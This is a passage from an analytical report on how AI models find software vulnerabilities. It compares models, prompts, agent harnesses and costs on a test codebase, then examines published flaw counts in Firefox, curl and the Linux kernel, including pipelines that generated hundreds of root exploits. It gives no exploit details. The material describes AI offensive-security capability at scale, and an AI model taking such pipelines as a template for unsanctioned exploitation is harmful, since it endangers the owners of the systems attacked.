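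where T is the number of confirmed findings, F the number rejected, U the number left unresolved and B the number held up at the proof stage. Some of the findings in U and B may be real, which would make the rate too high. A false-positive rate, the quantity needed for Bayes' rule, would require knowing how much of Conduit's code is safe, and nobody knows that.

The false-report rate also depends on how strictly a model reviews its own work. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 had the lowest rate, 5.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 5.9%. But when Galea Curmi and Wilde checked the reports that 12 of the setups had dropped, they found that the DeepSeek model had kept only 77% of its real findings, while Sol had kept 98%. The DeepSeek model's low rate therefore came partly from discarding good reports. Across the 12 setups, the models dropped about 10% of their real findings.

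### Older and newer models

The next table compares successive models from four developers by the number of confirmed vulnerabilities they found:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average | False-report rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 81 | 62 | 71.5 | 28.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 121 | 15.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72 | 82 | 77 | 22.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 82 | 86.5 | 6.5% |
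| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101 | 89 | 95 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | 62 | 65 | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 | 64 | 49.5 | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 76.5 | 15.8% |

Two runs are too few to show how much one model's results vary, but pooling all 24 setups gives a rough answer. If d is the difference between a setup's two runs, the variance of a single run is about

s² = (sum of all 24 values of d²) / (2 × 24)

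This gives a standard deviation s of about 9.7 flaws for a single run. Averaging two runs halves the variance, and subtracting one setup's average from another's doubles it, so the difference between two setups also has a standard deviation of about 9.7. Two setups' averages must therefore differ by about 20 flaws, or two standard deviations, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. This threshold is approximate because setups that find more flaws probably also vary more.

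GLM-5.3 found 49.5 more flaws per run than GLM-5.1, well beyond that threshold. Both models ran in the same simple agent program, mini-SWE-agent, so a change of program can't explain the gain. GLM-5.3 also produced fewer bad reports, about 21 per run compared with 28. The gains from Kimi K2.6 to K3 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol are small enough to be due to chance.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 ran with high reasoning effort the first time and maximum effort the second. They found 68 and 35 vulnerabilities with high effort, and 62 and 64 with maximum effort. The apparent fall from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, before a recovery with Opus 5, therefore comes entirely from the first run. Opus 5 used high effort both times and found 67 and 86, so it's not clear that it finds more vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, which found 68 at that setting. The drop in the false-report rate from 20% to 16% could also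 be chance, with a p-value of about 30% even if every report were independent.

Opus 5 did improve at finding ordinary bugs, which make a program misbehave but don't help an attacker. It found 137.5 of these per run, compared with 34.5 for Opus 4.6. Opus 5 ranks third of the 24 setups by all confirmed defects but eleventh by vulnerabilities alone. GPT-5.5 ranks fourteenth by all defects, seventh by vulnerabilities and third by vulnerabilities rated critical or high.

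### A longer prompt

In a second experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four of the models different instructions. The minimal prompt is a few sentences asking the model to review the code for vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt, which all 24 setups had used in the main experiment, tells the model to think like an attacker. It also lists more than two dozen kinds of flaw and explains when not to report one. A third version adds information about the program's structure to the engineered prompt. The table gives the average number of confirmed flaws over two runs:

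| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt with program context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

GPT-5.5 leads Composer-2.5, a cheaper model from the coding company Cursor, by 80 flaws to 72.5 with the minimal prompt, but trails it by 86.5 to 91.5 with the engineered prompt. Both gaps are well under 20 flaws, so the reversal could be luck.

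GLM-5.1 found 38% as many flaws as GPT-5.5 with the minimal prompt and 83% as many with the engineered one, a change too large to be luck. Most of GPT-5.5's large lead with the minimal prompt was therefore an elicitation gap, which a tester using only that prompt would miss. But GLM-5.1's false-report rate also rose from 13% to 28% with the engineered prompt, while the other three models' rates fell.

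### Prompt or program context

The program context comes from CodeQL, the code-search program that noperator also used. The context lists which functions call each other, where outside input enters the program and which sensitive operations that input might reach. In their main comparison, Galea Curmi and Wilde tested the minimal prompt against the engineered prompt with this context. With the engineered prompt and context, Gemma found 96% more flaws, GLM-5.1 found 38% more and Composer-2.5 found 20% more, while GPT-5.5 found the same number. They conclude that weaker models benefit most from a better harness.

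This comparison changes both the prompt and the context. The middle column of the table separates their effects. Adding the context to the engineered prompt raised Gemma's total by 4.5 flaws but lowered Composer-2.5's by 4.5, GPT-5.5's by 6.5 and GLM-5.1's by 29.5. Only GLM-5.1's change is too large to be noise. The study therefore gives good evidence that instructions matter but little that this context helps. Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that their main comparison doesn't isolate the context.

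Results also varied a great deal between runs. With the prompt and context, GPT-5.5 found ten fewer flaws than with the minimal prompt in the first run and ten more in the second, for an average change of zero.

GLM-5.1's costs raise a further doubt. Galea Curmi and Wilde tried adding each of six kinds of context to the engineered prompt, and GLM-5.1 found between 31.5 and 42 flaws with each, hardly more than with the minimal prompt. The runs with added context cost $13 to $24 each and the minimal-prompt runs cost $13, but the runs with the engineered prompt alone cost $71. Composer-2.5's costs follow the same pattern.

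The engineered-prompt results come from the main experiment and all the others from the second. Every kind of added context may have made GLM-5.1 stop early, or the two experiments may have differed in some other way. If they did, the prompt doesn't explain all of the jump from 30.5 to 71.5. Rerunning the engineered prompt in the second experiment would show which explanation is right.

The context looked more helpful in a smaller test on 21 CyberGym bugs. All four models were told which file contained the bug, and each found one or two more bugs with the context than without it. For any one model, a gain that small could be due to chance. GLM-5.1, which had done much worse with the same context on Conduit, went from 8 bugs to 10.

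One kind of context was a tool for looking up connections between functions on demand. GPT-5.5 used it in all 70 batches of files, while Gemma used it in only 6 of 64 and often called it incorrectly. Two models with the same harness can therefore work with quite different information.

Anthropic also found in December 2026 that the simplest methods worked best when it compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which rarely cause a crash. Its researchers tested the methods on historical bugs and also looked for new ones. Only the historical bugs allow a full comparison, because nobody can count the unknown bugs that a method missed. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports findings in macOS, the Rust compiler, the chip-security project Caliptra and eBPF, the part of Linux that runs small programs inside the kernel.

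### The same model in different agent software

In the study of Conduit, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex, Composer-2.5 in Cursor's agent, the Claude models in Anthropic's agent, and most of the others in mini-SWE-agent. A difference in results between setups that used different agents may come from the agent software rather than the model.

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. Each task gives the model a branch in a real C or C++ program, a point where execution can go one way or another, and the model has to write an input that makes the program take it. A fuzzer has already reached every target branch, so all 60 tasks have a solution. The skill is useful for writing a PoC, which also has to steer a program to a particular place, but a high score doesn't show that a model can recognise a flaw, because the tasks don't require finding one.

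In the version of the test where models could check how close they were, the success rates were:

| Model | Claude Code | Developer's own agent | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | – | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | – | 20.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.0% | 16.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | – | 1.7% |

GLM-5.2 is ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code and behind it in Terminus 2, a general-purpose agent program. Either difference could be due to chance, but the drop from the first column to the last is large for most of the models. Some Terminus 2 rates are based on fewer than 60 runs because they exclude runs without a valid score. Kimi K2.6 succeeded once in Terminus 2, so its 3.7% rate is probably one success in 27 scored runs.

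Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max both did about twice as well in Claude Code, made by a competitor, as in their own developers' agents. Kimi K2.6 succeeded at 21 of 60 tasks in Claude Code and 10 of 60 in its developer's agent, a difference with a p-value of about 4%. Testers sometimes run each model in its developer's own software because they assume it will do best there, but that was not true of these two models.

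Kimi K2.6 solved more tasks in Kimi Code than in Terminus 2, even though it typically made fewer tool calls per task (68 versus 242), so greater effort doesn't explain the gap between the harnesses.

Shi and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of GLM-5.1 in Claude Code. Its success rate was 25.0% with low effort, 28.3% with medium and 38.3% with high. The difference between low and high effort, 15 successes against 23, could be chance (p ≈ 0.17). Still, a 38.3% success rate would move GLM-5.1 from last to third among the seven models run in Claude Code at default settings. Those defaults may not represent equal effort across models, and the Opus runs on Conduit have the same problem because their settings differed.

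### What one run misses

Each setup scanned Conduit twice under nearly the same conditions, and the two runs often found different flaws. GLM-5.3 found 127 flaws in the first run and 115 in the second, with 82 in common. That makes 160 distinct flaws, of which an average run found 76%. Across the 24 setups, this share ranged from 68% to 91%.

GLM-5.3 found 160 flaws, the most of any setup, but only 60% of the 265 that all the setups found together. A single run of the best setup found less than half of the 265. Thirty-eight flaws (14%) were each found by only one of the 24 models.

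Conduit has more flaws than the 265. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed another 65 defects, some of them ordinary bugs, when they added the results of the prompt experiment and the reports that models had dropped. The main runs had already turned up 776 vulnerabilities and bugs. The true share that GLM-5.3 found is therefore at most 60%.

### Estimating the flaws still unfound

The overlap between two runs gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, return them to the lake, catch a second batch and see how many have marks.

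Suppose a codebase has N flaws, the first run finds n₁ of them, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both. If every flaw is equally easy to find and the runs are independent, the share of the second run's flaws that the first run had already found, m/n₂, should be close to the share of all flaws that the first run found, n₁/N. Rearranging gives

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, one run finds 50 flaws and another finds 40, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 50 × 40 / 20 = 100 flaws. Together the runs find 70 distinct flaws, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

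Applied to five of the setups that scanned Conduit, the formula gives:

| Setup | Run 1 | Run 2 | In both | Distinct flaws found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 160 | 178 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 82 | 62 | 111 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 105 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | 62 | 47 | 83 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 | 23 |

Every estimate is far below the 265 flaws that the setups found together. GLM-5.3's runs alone give an estimate of 18 remaining flaws, but the other setups found at least 105 that GLM-5.3 missed. Gemma's second run found every flaw from its first again, so the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining flaws.

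The estimates are too low because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a codebase has 50 easy flaws, which a run finds 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it finds 10% of the time. Each run finds about 50 flaws, mostly easy ones, so about 41 appear in both runs. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61, when the true number is 100. Together the two runs find about 59, so the estimate implies that about two flaws remain, when about 41 do.

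An estimate from two runs of the same setup is best read as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep searching, but a low one doesn't show that the code is nearly clean, because the model may just have found most of what it is able to find.

The formula gives too large a total if each method is good at finding flaws that the other misses, because the overlap is then small. The same happens if developers fix a bug as soon as one method reports it, because the other method can no longer find it.

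Google's experience with V8 shows how much this can matter. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared BigSleep, a bug-finding system based on a language model, with Fuzzilli, a conventional fuzzer. Over six months BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap. Groß warns that this way of counting tends to understate the overlap, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found an overlap of roughly 60%.

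If the percentages are shares of all distinct bugs, a 25% overlap means about 16 bugs in common, and the formula gives a total of 104. A 60% overlap would mean about 31 in common and a total of 54. A tester therefore needs to know whether both searches had a fair chance of finding the same bugs before using the formula. At either overlap, many of the bugs could be found by only one of the two methods, and Groß recommends using both.

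### Three models and one shared issue

The security company Echo found even less overlap between models. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects, with the same harness and validation process. The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker couldn't reach, which left 121 distinct issues. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two models, and 100 were found by only one.

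Echo concludes that a defender who relies on one model may miss what an attacker finds with another. The numbers give this some support, but they don't show how much of the disagreement is due to the models. On Conduit, GLM-5.3's two runs shared only 51% of their flaws, and Kimi K2.6's shared 41%. A second run of any of Echo's models would probably also have found many issues that the first run didn't. Running each model twice would show how much its findings vary between runs, and only disagreement beyond that level is evidence of a difference between models.

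The share of issues found by just one model, 83% on Echo and 14% on Conduit, is also hard to compare. Conduit had 24 models making two runs each, so a second model had many more chances to find each flaw. In SWE-Test's open-ended search, five models worked for 12 hours on each of 11 programs that a fuzzer had already tested for 72 hours. They made 18 confirmed finds of 13 distinct bugs, so some bugs had more than one finder.

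The validation results are more reliable. The models rated 55 of the 121 issues high or critical, and automated PoC tests confirmed that severity for 31 of the 55. In one software package, GLM-5.3 rated an issue critical, Mythos 5.1 rated it high and GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour. After testing, Echo rated it low. The results of a comparison that counts only serious flaws will therefore depend heavily on who rates their severity.

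### Cost per confirmed flaw

Mythos 5.1 found the most valid issues in Echo's test, but its search cost $303, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. On Conduit, the cost per confirmed vulnerability ranged from about $0.01 for Gemma to $2.90 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of these costs are actual charges, and Galea Curmi and Wilde estimated others from token counts.

The figures cover the scan and the model's review of its own reports, but not the later checks. If checking a report costs c dollars and a share r of the reports prove false, someone has to check 1/(1 − r) reports for each confirmed flaw. The full cost is therefore

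cost per confirmed flaw = scanning cost per flaw + c / (1 − r)

The last column of the next table assumes an invented cost of $5 per check:

| Setup | Scanning cost per flaw | False-report rate | Cost with $5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.10 | 30.1% | $7.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.11 | 10.6% | $5.70 |
| Composer-2.5 | $0.22 | 11.2% | $5.85 |
| GLM-5.3 | $0.87 | 15.0% | $6.75 |
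| GLM-5.1 | $0.99 | 28.4% | $7.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.25 | 6.5% | $6.60 |

Finding a flaw with GPT-5.5 costs more than twelve times as much as with DeepSeek V4 Flash before the cost of checks is included, but 9% less once it is. GPT-5.5 also becomes cheaper than GLM-5.1 when a check costs more than about $0.80.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Sol, does well on both measures. Its two runs found 130 distinct flaws for about $23 in total, while an average GPT-5.5 run found 86.5 for $108. More Luna runs would be cheap, but the overlap between the first two suggests they would find fewer and fewer new flaws. Some of the money might be better spent on a different model, since Luna's two runs missed 135 flaws that the other setups found.

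## Counts of new flaws in Firefox, curl and the Linux kernel

All 24 setups that scanned Conduit searched the same version of the program. But the totals that companies announce for well-known software usually come from separate searches, months apart, with different tools and budgets. In Firefox, the count rose from 22 flaws with Claude Opus 4.6 to 271 with Mythos Preview. In OpenAI's searches of the Linux kernel, it rose from 166 in July 2026 to 948 in October. Nobody knows how many flaws either program contained at the start.

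### From 22 Firefox flaws to 271

Anthropic's researchers ran the first Firefox search in February 2026. Opus 4.6 found the 22 flaws in two weeks, and 14 of them were rated high-severity. Those 14 are equal to nearly a fifth of the number of high-severity bugs Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

Mozilla ran the later search itself, and its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. About two thirds of the bugs in each search were high-severity, so minor bugs don't explain the larger total. The figure of 180 is roughly two and a half times the number of high-severity bugs fixed in 2025.

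Mozilla bases a high severity rating on the type of crash and assumes that an attacker could exploit any such bug with enough effort, so the rating doesn't mean that anyone has built an attack. Some of the bugs are useful only to an attacker who has already taken over the process that displays a web page. Mythos Preview's 181 exploits came from a different set of bugs, found by Opus 4.6.

The total also depends on what counts as one flaw. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally, so the security advisory for Firefox 150 doesn't list all 271 bugs separately. Three shared entries cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in all. These include bugs from fuzzing, manual inspection and other models, so if all 271 are among them, the other 45 were found by other means.

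Mozilla normally gives each bug that outsiders report its own entry. If it did so for the 22 flaws from February, Opus 4.6 would have 22 entries and Mythos Preview only three. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs in total, all of them genuine, so most were presumably ordinary bugs that didn't count as vulnerabilities.

### What changed besides the model

Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs. It says that 111 of them came from internal work other than the 271, split roughly into thirds, which gives these approximate figures:

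| How the bug was found | Bugs fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in Mozilla's pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 of the 423 bugs, or 73%. Without those, Mozilla would still have fixed about 115, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026. Other models might have found some of the 308 if Mythos Preview had not been available, so the number that only it could have found is probably smaller.

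The harness changed between the two searches. In Mozilla's early experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the code without running it and produced too many false reports to be practical. After Anthropic sent its findings in February, Mozilla built a harness on top of its fuzzing system so that a model could write and run test cases to check suspected flaws.

Mozilla first used this harness with Opus 4.6 to look for ways to escape Firefox's sandbox. Engineers watched the runs and adjusted the prompts, then ran many searches at once on separate virtual machines, each assigned to one file. They also built tools to remove duplicates, track bugs and get fixes released. More than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort.

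The search also covered more kinds of attack. When looking for a sandbox escape, the model could change Firefox's code inside the sandboxed process to imitate an attacker who had already taken over that process. Fuzzers are poor at finding sandbox escapes, so the search covered code that earlier methods had examined less thoroughly.

Mozilla credits both more capable models and better techniques for using them, without saying how much each contributed. It found that a better model improved every stage of the pipeline, from noticing bugs to writing test cases and explaining the damage a bug could do. It also reports finding an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 in the new harness, but gives no number. That number is what a reader would need to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness:

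| Model | Anthropic's February search | Mozilla's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | no figure |
| Claude Mythos Preview | not tested | 271 |

If Opus 4.6 would have found 130 flaws in Mozilla's pipeline with the same budget and scope as Mythos Preview, then the move to the pipeline raised the count about sixfold and the newer model roughly doubled it. If Opus 4.6 would have found only 40, the newer model accounts for most of the increase. The 37 or so April fixes from other models don't show which estimate is closer, because Mozilla doesn't say how many runs those models had or what they cost.

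Firefox's defences also affected the count. Mozilla had already changed the browser's design to block a class of sandbox escapes. The models tried that route many times and failed, according to Mozilla's logs. The same models might have found more flaws in a browser without this protection.

### Published flaws at 21 organisations

Epoch AI counted published high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 notable organisations with access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

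Spending on such searches also rose sharply. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme. That would pay for up to five million runs at $20 each, roughly the average cost in its OpenBSD search.

The number of flaws found is the amount spent on searching multiplied by the flaws found per dollar. If the organisations spent ten times as much in May as in a typical month of 2025, they found only about a third as many flaws per dollar as before. If they spent twice as much, they found 1.8 times as many per dollar. Epoch AI's count is consistent with both cases.

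The count is also uncertain because organisations often publish a flaw weeks or months after finding it. Some of the flaws published in April may have come from earlier searches, and many found in April and May were still missing from the count. An organisation that groups several bugs into one entry, as Mozilla does, would also add far fewer entries than the number of bugs it found.

Some of the organisations reported large gains. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Those models included OpenAI's as well as Mythos Preview, so this is weak evidence that any one model made the difference. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no new classes of vulnerability.

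Anthropic's test on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects controls the number of attempts better. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes there as Opus 4.6, which suggests a real improvement in finding flaws, though a much smaller one than the twelvefold increase in Firefox. A count of crashes would miss any improvement in finding flaws that don't cause crashes.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very capable at finding flaws, but earlier models were already very good at it. It thinks the model's advantage is more that it produces fewer false reports and better judges which flaws matter. Anthropic's own figures support the point about judgment. Professional reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. However, Anthropic sent reviewers the bugs it considered most severe, so agreement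 may be lower for the rest.

### One low-severity flaw in curl

The strongest evidence against a jump comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and an earlier post on the same blog, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg describes the results of a Mythos scan in May. Someone with access to the model ran it on 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report.

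The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives that described behaviour already explained in curl's documentation, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability. Epoch AI counts four false positives because it includes that bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs that it didn't list as vulnerabilities, with hardly any mistakes.

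Stenberg concluded that Mythos might be slightly better than earlier tools, but not enough to make a significant difference. Those tools, including AISLE's tool and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of these were for vulnerabilities. Stenberg noted that the first tools had more and easier bugs to find, so comparing the totals isn't entirely fair to the later ones.

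A single scan with an unknown budget is too little to support Epoch AI's inference that earlier AI tools had apparently already found every vulnerability that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. On Conduit, a second run of the same setup often found flaws that the first had missed, and Mitchell reports that three models found only one issue in common in the same code.

The curl code also had many flaws. Soon after the scan, halfway through the release cycle, the project had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. Researchers, many of them using AI, were sending more than one security report a day, about twice the rate of 2025.

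If the twelve include the flaw from the Mythos scan, the other eleven came from elsewhere. Most were probably in the code when the scan ran, so the scan missed them, and a lack of remaining flaws can't explain why it found only one. This doesn't show that Mythos is worse than the tools that found the others, because those finds came from many people making many attempts.

As of May, curl's last high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023, and all later ones had been of low or medium severity. The project later moved a release up to October 14, 2026, to fix a high-severity flaw along with 21 less serious ones.

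In another AI search of curl, 41 of 45 findings were real problems, but Stenberg called their severity trivial and considered withdrawing from the effort if this continued. A model can therefore have a low false-report rate and still take up maintainers' time with minor bugs.

### How fixing bugs lowers the next count

Earlier fixes put a later model at a disadvantage when people compare totals. Suppose a program has 60 easy flaws and 40 hard ones. On each run, an older model finds 90% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, and a newer model finds 95% and 40%. The older model searches first and finds 58 flaws, which the developers fix. That leaves 6 easy flaws and 36 hard ones. The expected counts are:

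| Code searched | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 58 | 73 |
| Program after the older model's finds are fixed | 9 | 20 |

The public would see counts of 58 for the older model and 20 for the newer one, although the newer one is better at finding both kinds of flaw. On the original program, the newer model would have found 26% more flaws than the older one. On the cleaned program, it finds more than twice as many as the older model would, because most of the remaining flaws are the hard ones, where its advantage is larger.

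Earlier fixes, which leave fewer flaws to find, may explain much of the difference between Firefox and curl. The 22 Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in February were few compared with the 271 that Mythos Preview later found, so those fixes probably had little effect on the Firefox comparison. In curl, AI tools had already led to at least 200 fixes. curl is also a smaller program and had been through years of fuzzing and paid audits.

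Finding and fixing bugs doesn't always make later totals smaller, because a new harness can reach code that earlier searches didn't cover, and developers keep adding code with new bugs. Mozilla says it has not found all the hidden bugs in Firefox.

### 948 root exploits in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is much larger than curl, and its flaw totals depend just as much on what people count. In April, AI Beat (2026) reported five confirmed patches from Nicholas Carlini's search of the kernel with Claude. One of the flaws had been in the code since 2003. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* announced that the company's cybersecurity model had exploited 948 kernel flaws in one run costing $1.2 million.

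Each of the 948 flaws lets someone with a limited account on a computer gain root access, which means full control of the computer. An attacker needs the account first, so these flaws alone don't let a stranger break in over the internet.

*$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the fullest account of the stages. In the mid-October run, AI agents first chose 5,034 areas to examine, covering 2.8 million lines, or about 7% of the code. In 12 hours, they reported 2,308 suspected flaws. Other agents then wrote test programs and ran them in virtual machines with tools that detect memory errors, reproducing 1,724 of the flaws in 30 hours.

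The agents next tried to build attacks on standard Linux with its usual protections on. They produced 1,169 exploits that gained root access and 291 demonstrations of information leaks. Removing repeats among the root exploits left 948 distinct flaws. The next table divides the whole bill, $1,213,430, by the number of results at each stage:

| Stage | Results | Share of previous stage | Total cost per result |
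|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 | – | $526 |
| Reproduced flaws | 1,724 | 74.7% | $704 |
| Root exploits | 1,169 | 67.8% | $1,038 |
| Distinct flaws with a root exploit | 948 | 81.1% | $1,280 |

About 41 of every 100 suspected flaws ended up as distinct, exploited flaws. The other 59 included some real flaws that the agents reproduced but that leaked information without giving root access, and others that were repeats. The agents didn't reproduce 584 of the suspected flaws. Antipov says they lacked the time or the right conditions, so the share of false reports at that stage could be anywhere from zero to 25%.

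OpenAI also found that it had miscounted 20 of 200 successful attacks in an early run. They had gained root access through a flaw other than the assigned one, so OpenAI tightened its checks. At the same error rate, it would have credited about 117 of the 1,169 exploits to the wrong flaw. Those attacks would still have been real, but repeatedly exploiting one easy flaw could have counted as success on many others, much as two bugs dominated the Firefox exploit test.

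The 948 flaws can't be scaled up to the whole kernel, because the agents chose the areas that looked most worth examining. The rest of the code probably has fewer exploitable flaws per line, so dividing by 7%, which gives about 13,500, would probably overestimate the total.

The model only drafted patches, which people had to review, although Leong (2026) writes in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* that it "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws. By the end of the ten-day study, the official code contained fixes for 61 of the flaws, another 43 had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion. Linux developers who had found the same flaws independently did some of that work. Carlini's five patches are more like these 61 fixes than the 948 exploits.

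### Two models and two budgets

OpenAI had done a similar search in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The budgets appear in Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026):

| | July, GPT-5.6 Sol | October, newer model | October divided by July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws exploited | 166 | 948 | 5.7 |
| Cost | $513,690 | $1,213,430 | 2.4 |
| Cost per flaw | $3,095 | $1,280 | 0.41 |

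The newer model exploited 5.7 times as many flaws on 2.4 times the budget, or about 2.4 times as many per dollar. Proportionally, the larger budget and the higher yield per dollar contributed almost equally to the increase.

To compare the models at the same budget, we need to know what Sol would have found with another $700,000. If Sol had found nothing more, its total would have stayed at 166, and the newer model's lead would have been 5.7-fold. If Sol had kept finding flaws at the same rate per dollar, its total would have reached about 392, and the lead would have been 2.4-fold. Searches usually find fewer new flaws per dollar as they go on, so the true ratio is probably between these two, provided that only the model and the budget changed.

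That condition may not hold. According to Bot Mutiny's account, both models used the same harness, but Radar Digital doesn't say whether OpenAI improved the pipeline between July and October. An improved pipeline would exaggerate the newer model's advantage in finding and exploiting flaws, as would refusals by Sol.

Fixing bugs has the opposite effect because it leaves fewer to find, and Linux developers had three more months to fix them before the October run. Strike's *GPT‑5.6‑Cyber*, a security company's blog post, says that OpenAI's researchers had also reported more than 400 flaws of the same kind in a popular operating system kernel, which it doesn't name. If that was Linux, those reports may have led developers to fix some of the flaws that were easiest to find. Flaws found in July that were still unpatched could have been counted again in October, and neither Antipov nor Radar Digital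 says how many of July's 166 were among the 948.

News reports also differ on which model did the October run. Fikar, in the Czech report *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*, calls it GPT-5.6 Cyber, while Bot Mutiny calls it GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber is more likely, because Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, describes the model as unreleased, and OpenAI had announced GPT-5.6-Cyber months earlier.

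Tests with a fixed list of tasks avoid depletion. Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware without planted flaws. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top tier. These results are evidence of a large improvement between the two generations, but they don't measure discovery alone, because a model can solve some challenges by exploiting a flaw that is already public.

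### The cost of a search and the cost of a lucky run

OpenAI's $1,280 per flaw includes the runs that failed. Anthropic's OpenBSD search, in which one of about a thousand runs found the 27-year-old flaw, shows how much lower a figure can look without them:

| What is divided | OpenBSD cost |
|---|---|
| The successful run alone | under $50 |
| The whole search, per run | under $20 |
| The whole search, per finding, if there were 36 to 60 others | about $330 to $540 |
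| The whole search, for the main flaw alone | under $20,000 |

The cost of finding the main flaw is the full $20,000, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Someone who values all the findings can divide that amount among them, though including minor bugs lowers the cost per finding. A similar search of FFmpeg, the video software, took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities.

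Even $20,000 may be too low a budget for someone planning to repeat the search. Each run covered a different file, so if a run on the right file finds the flaw only half the time, a full search also finds it half the time, and finding it costs $40,000 on average. We can't tell from one success whether the chance of finding it was 10% or 90%.

The $50 figure is still useful for estimating the cost of a run on a file that someone already suspects. The tests that gave other models the code containing Mythos Preview's showcase bugs measured something close to that cost. They left out the search for the right file, so comparing their low costs with $20,000 makes the other models look far cheaper than they would be in a real search.

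The $330 to $540 per OpenBSD finding also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's $1,280. OpenAI paid for a working root exploit and a draft patch for each flaw, while the OpenBSD findings varied in severity.

OpenAI compared its costs with past prizes for similar exploits at hacking competitions. At those rates, the 948 exploits would be worth $18.9 million to $66.3 million, or about $20,000 to $70,000 each. Prizes are not market prices, and a sponsor would be unlikely to pay the usual prize for hundreds of exploits at once.

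All these figures cover computing, not people's time. If a specialist spent two hours on each of OpenAI's 948 flaws at an assumed $100 an hour, the total would rise by about $190,000, or 16%. Human work can also cost far more than the scan. *Triaging AI Scanner Output Costs 400x More Than Running the Scan* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate by Contrast Security, which sells security software, that scanning a codebase of two million lines would cost $315 and sorting through the findings would cost $128,000. OpenAI's pipeline avoids much of that sorting by rejecting findings it can't reproduce, but the extra checks add to its computing costs.

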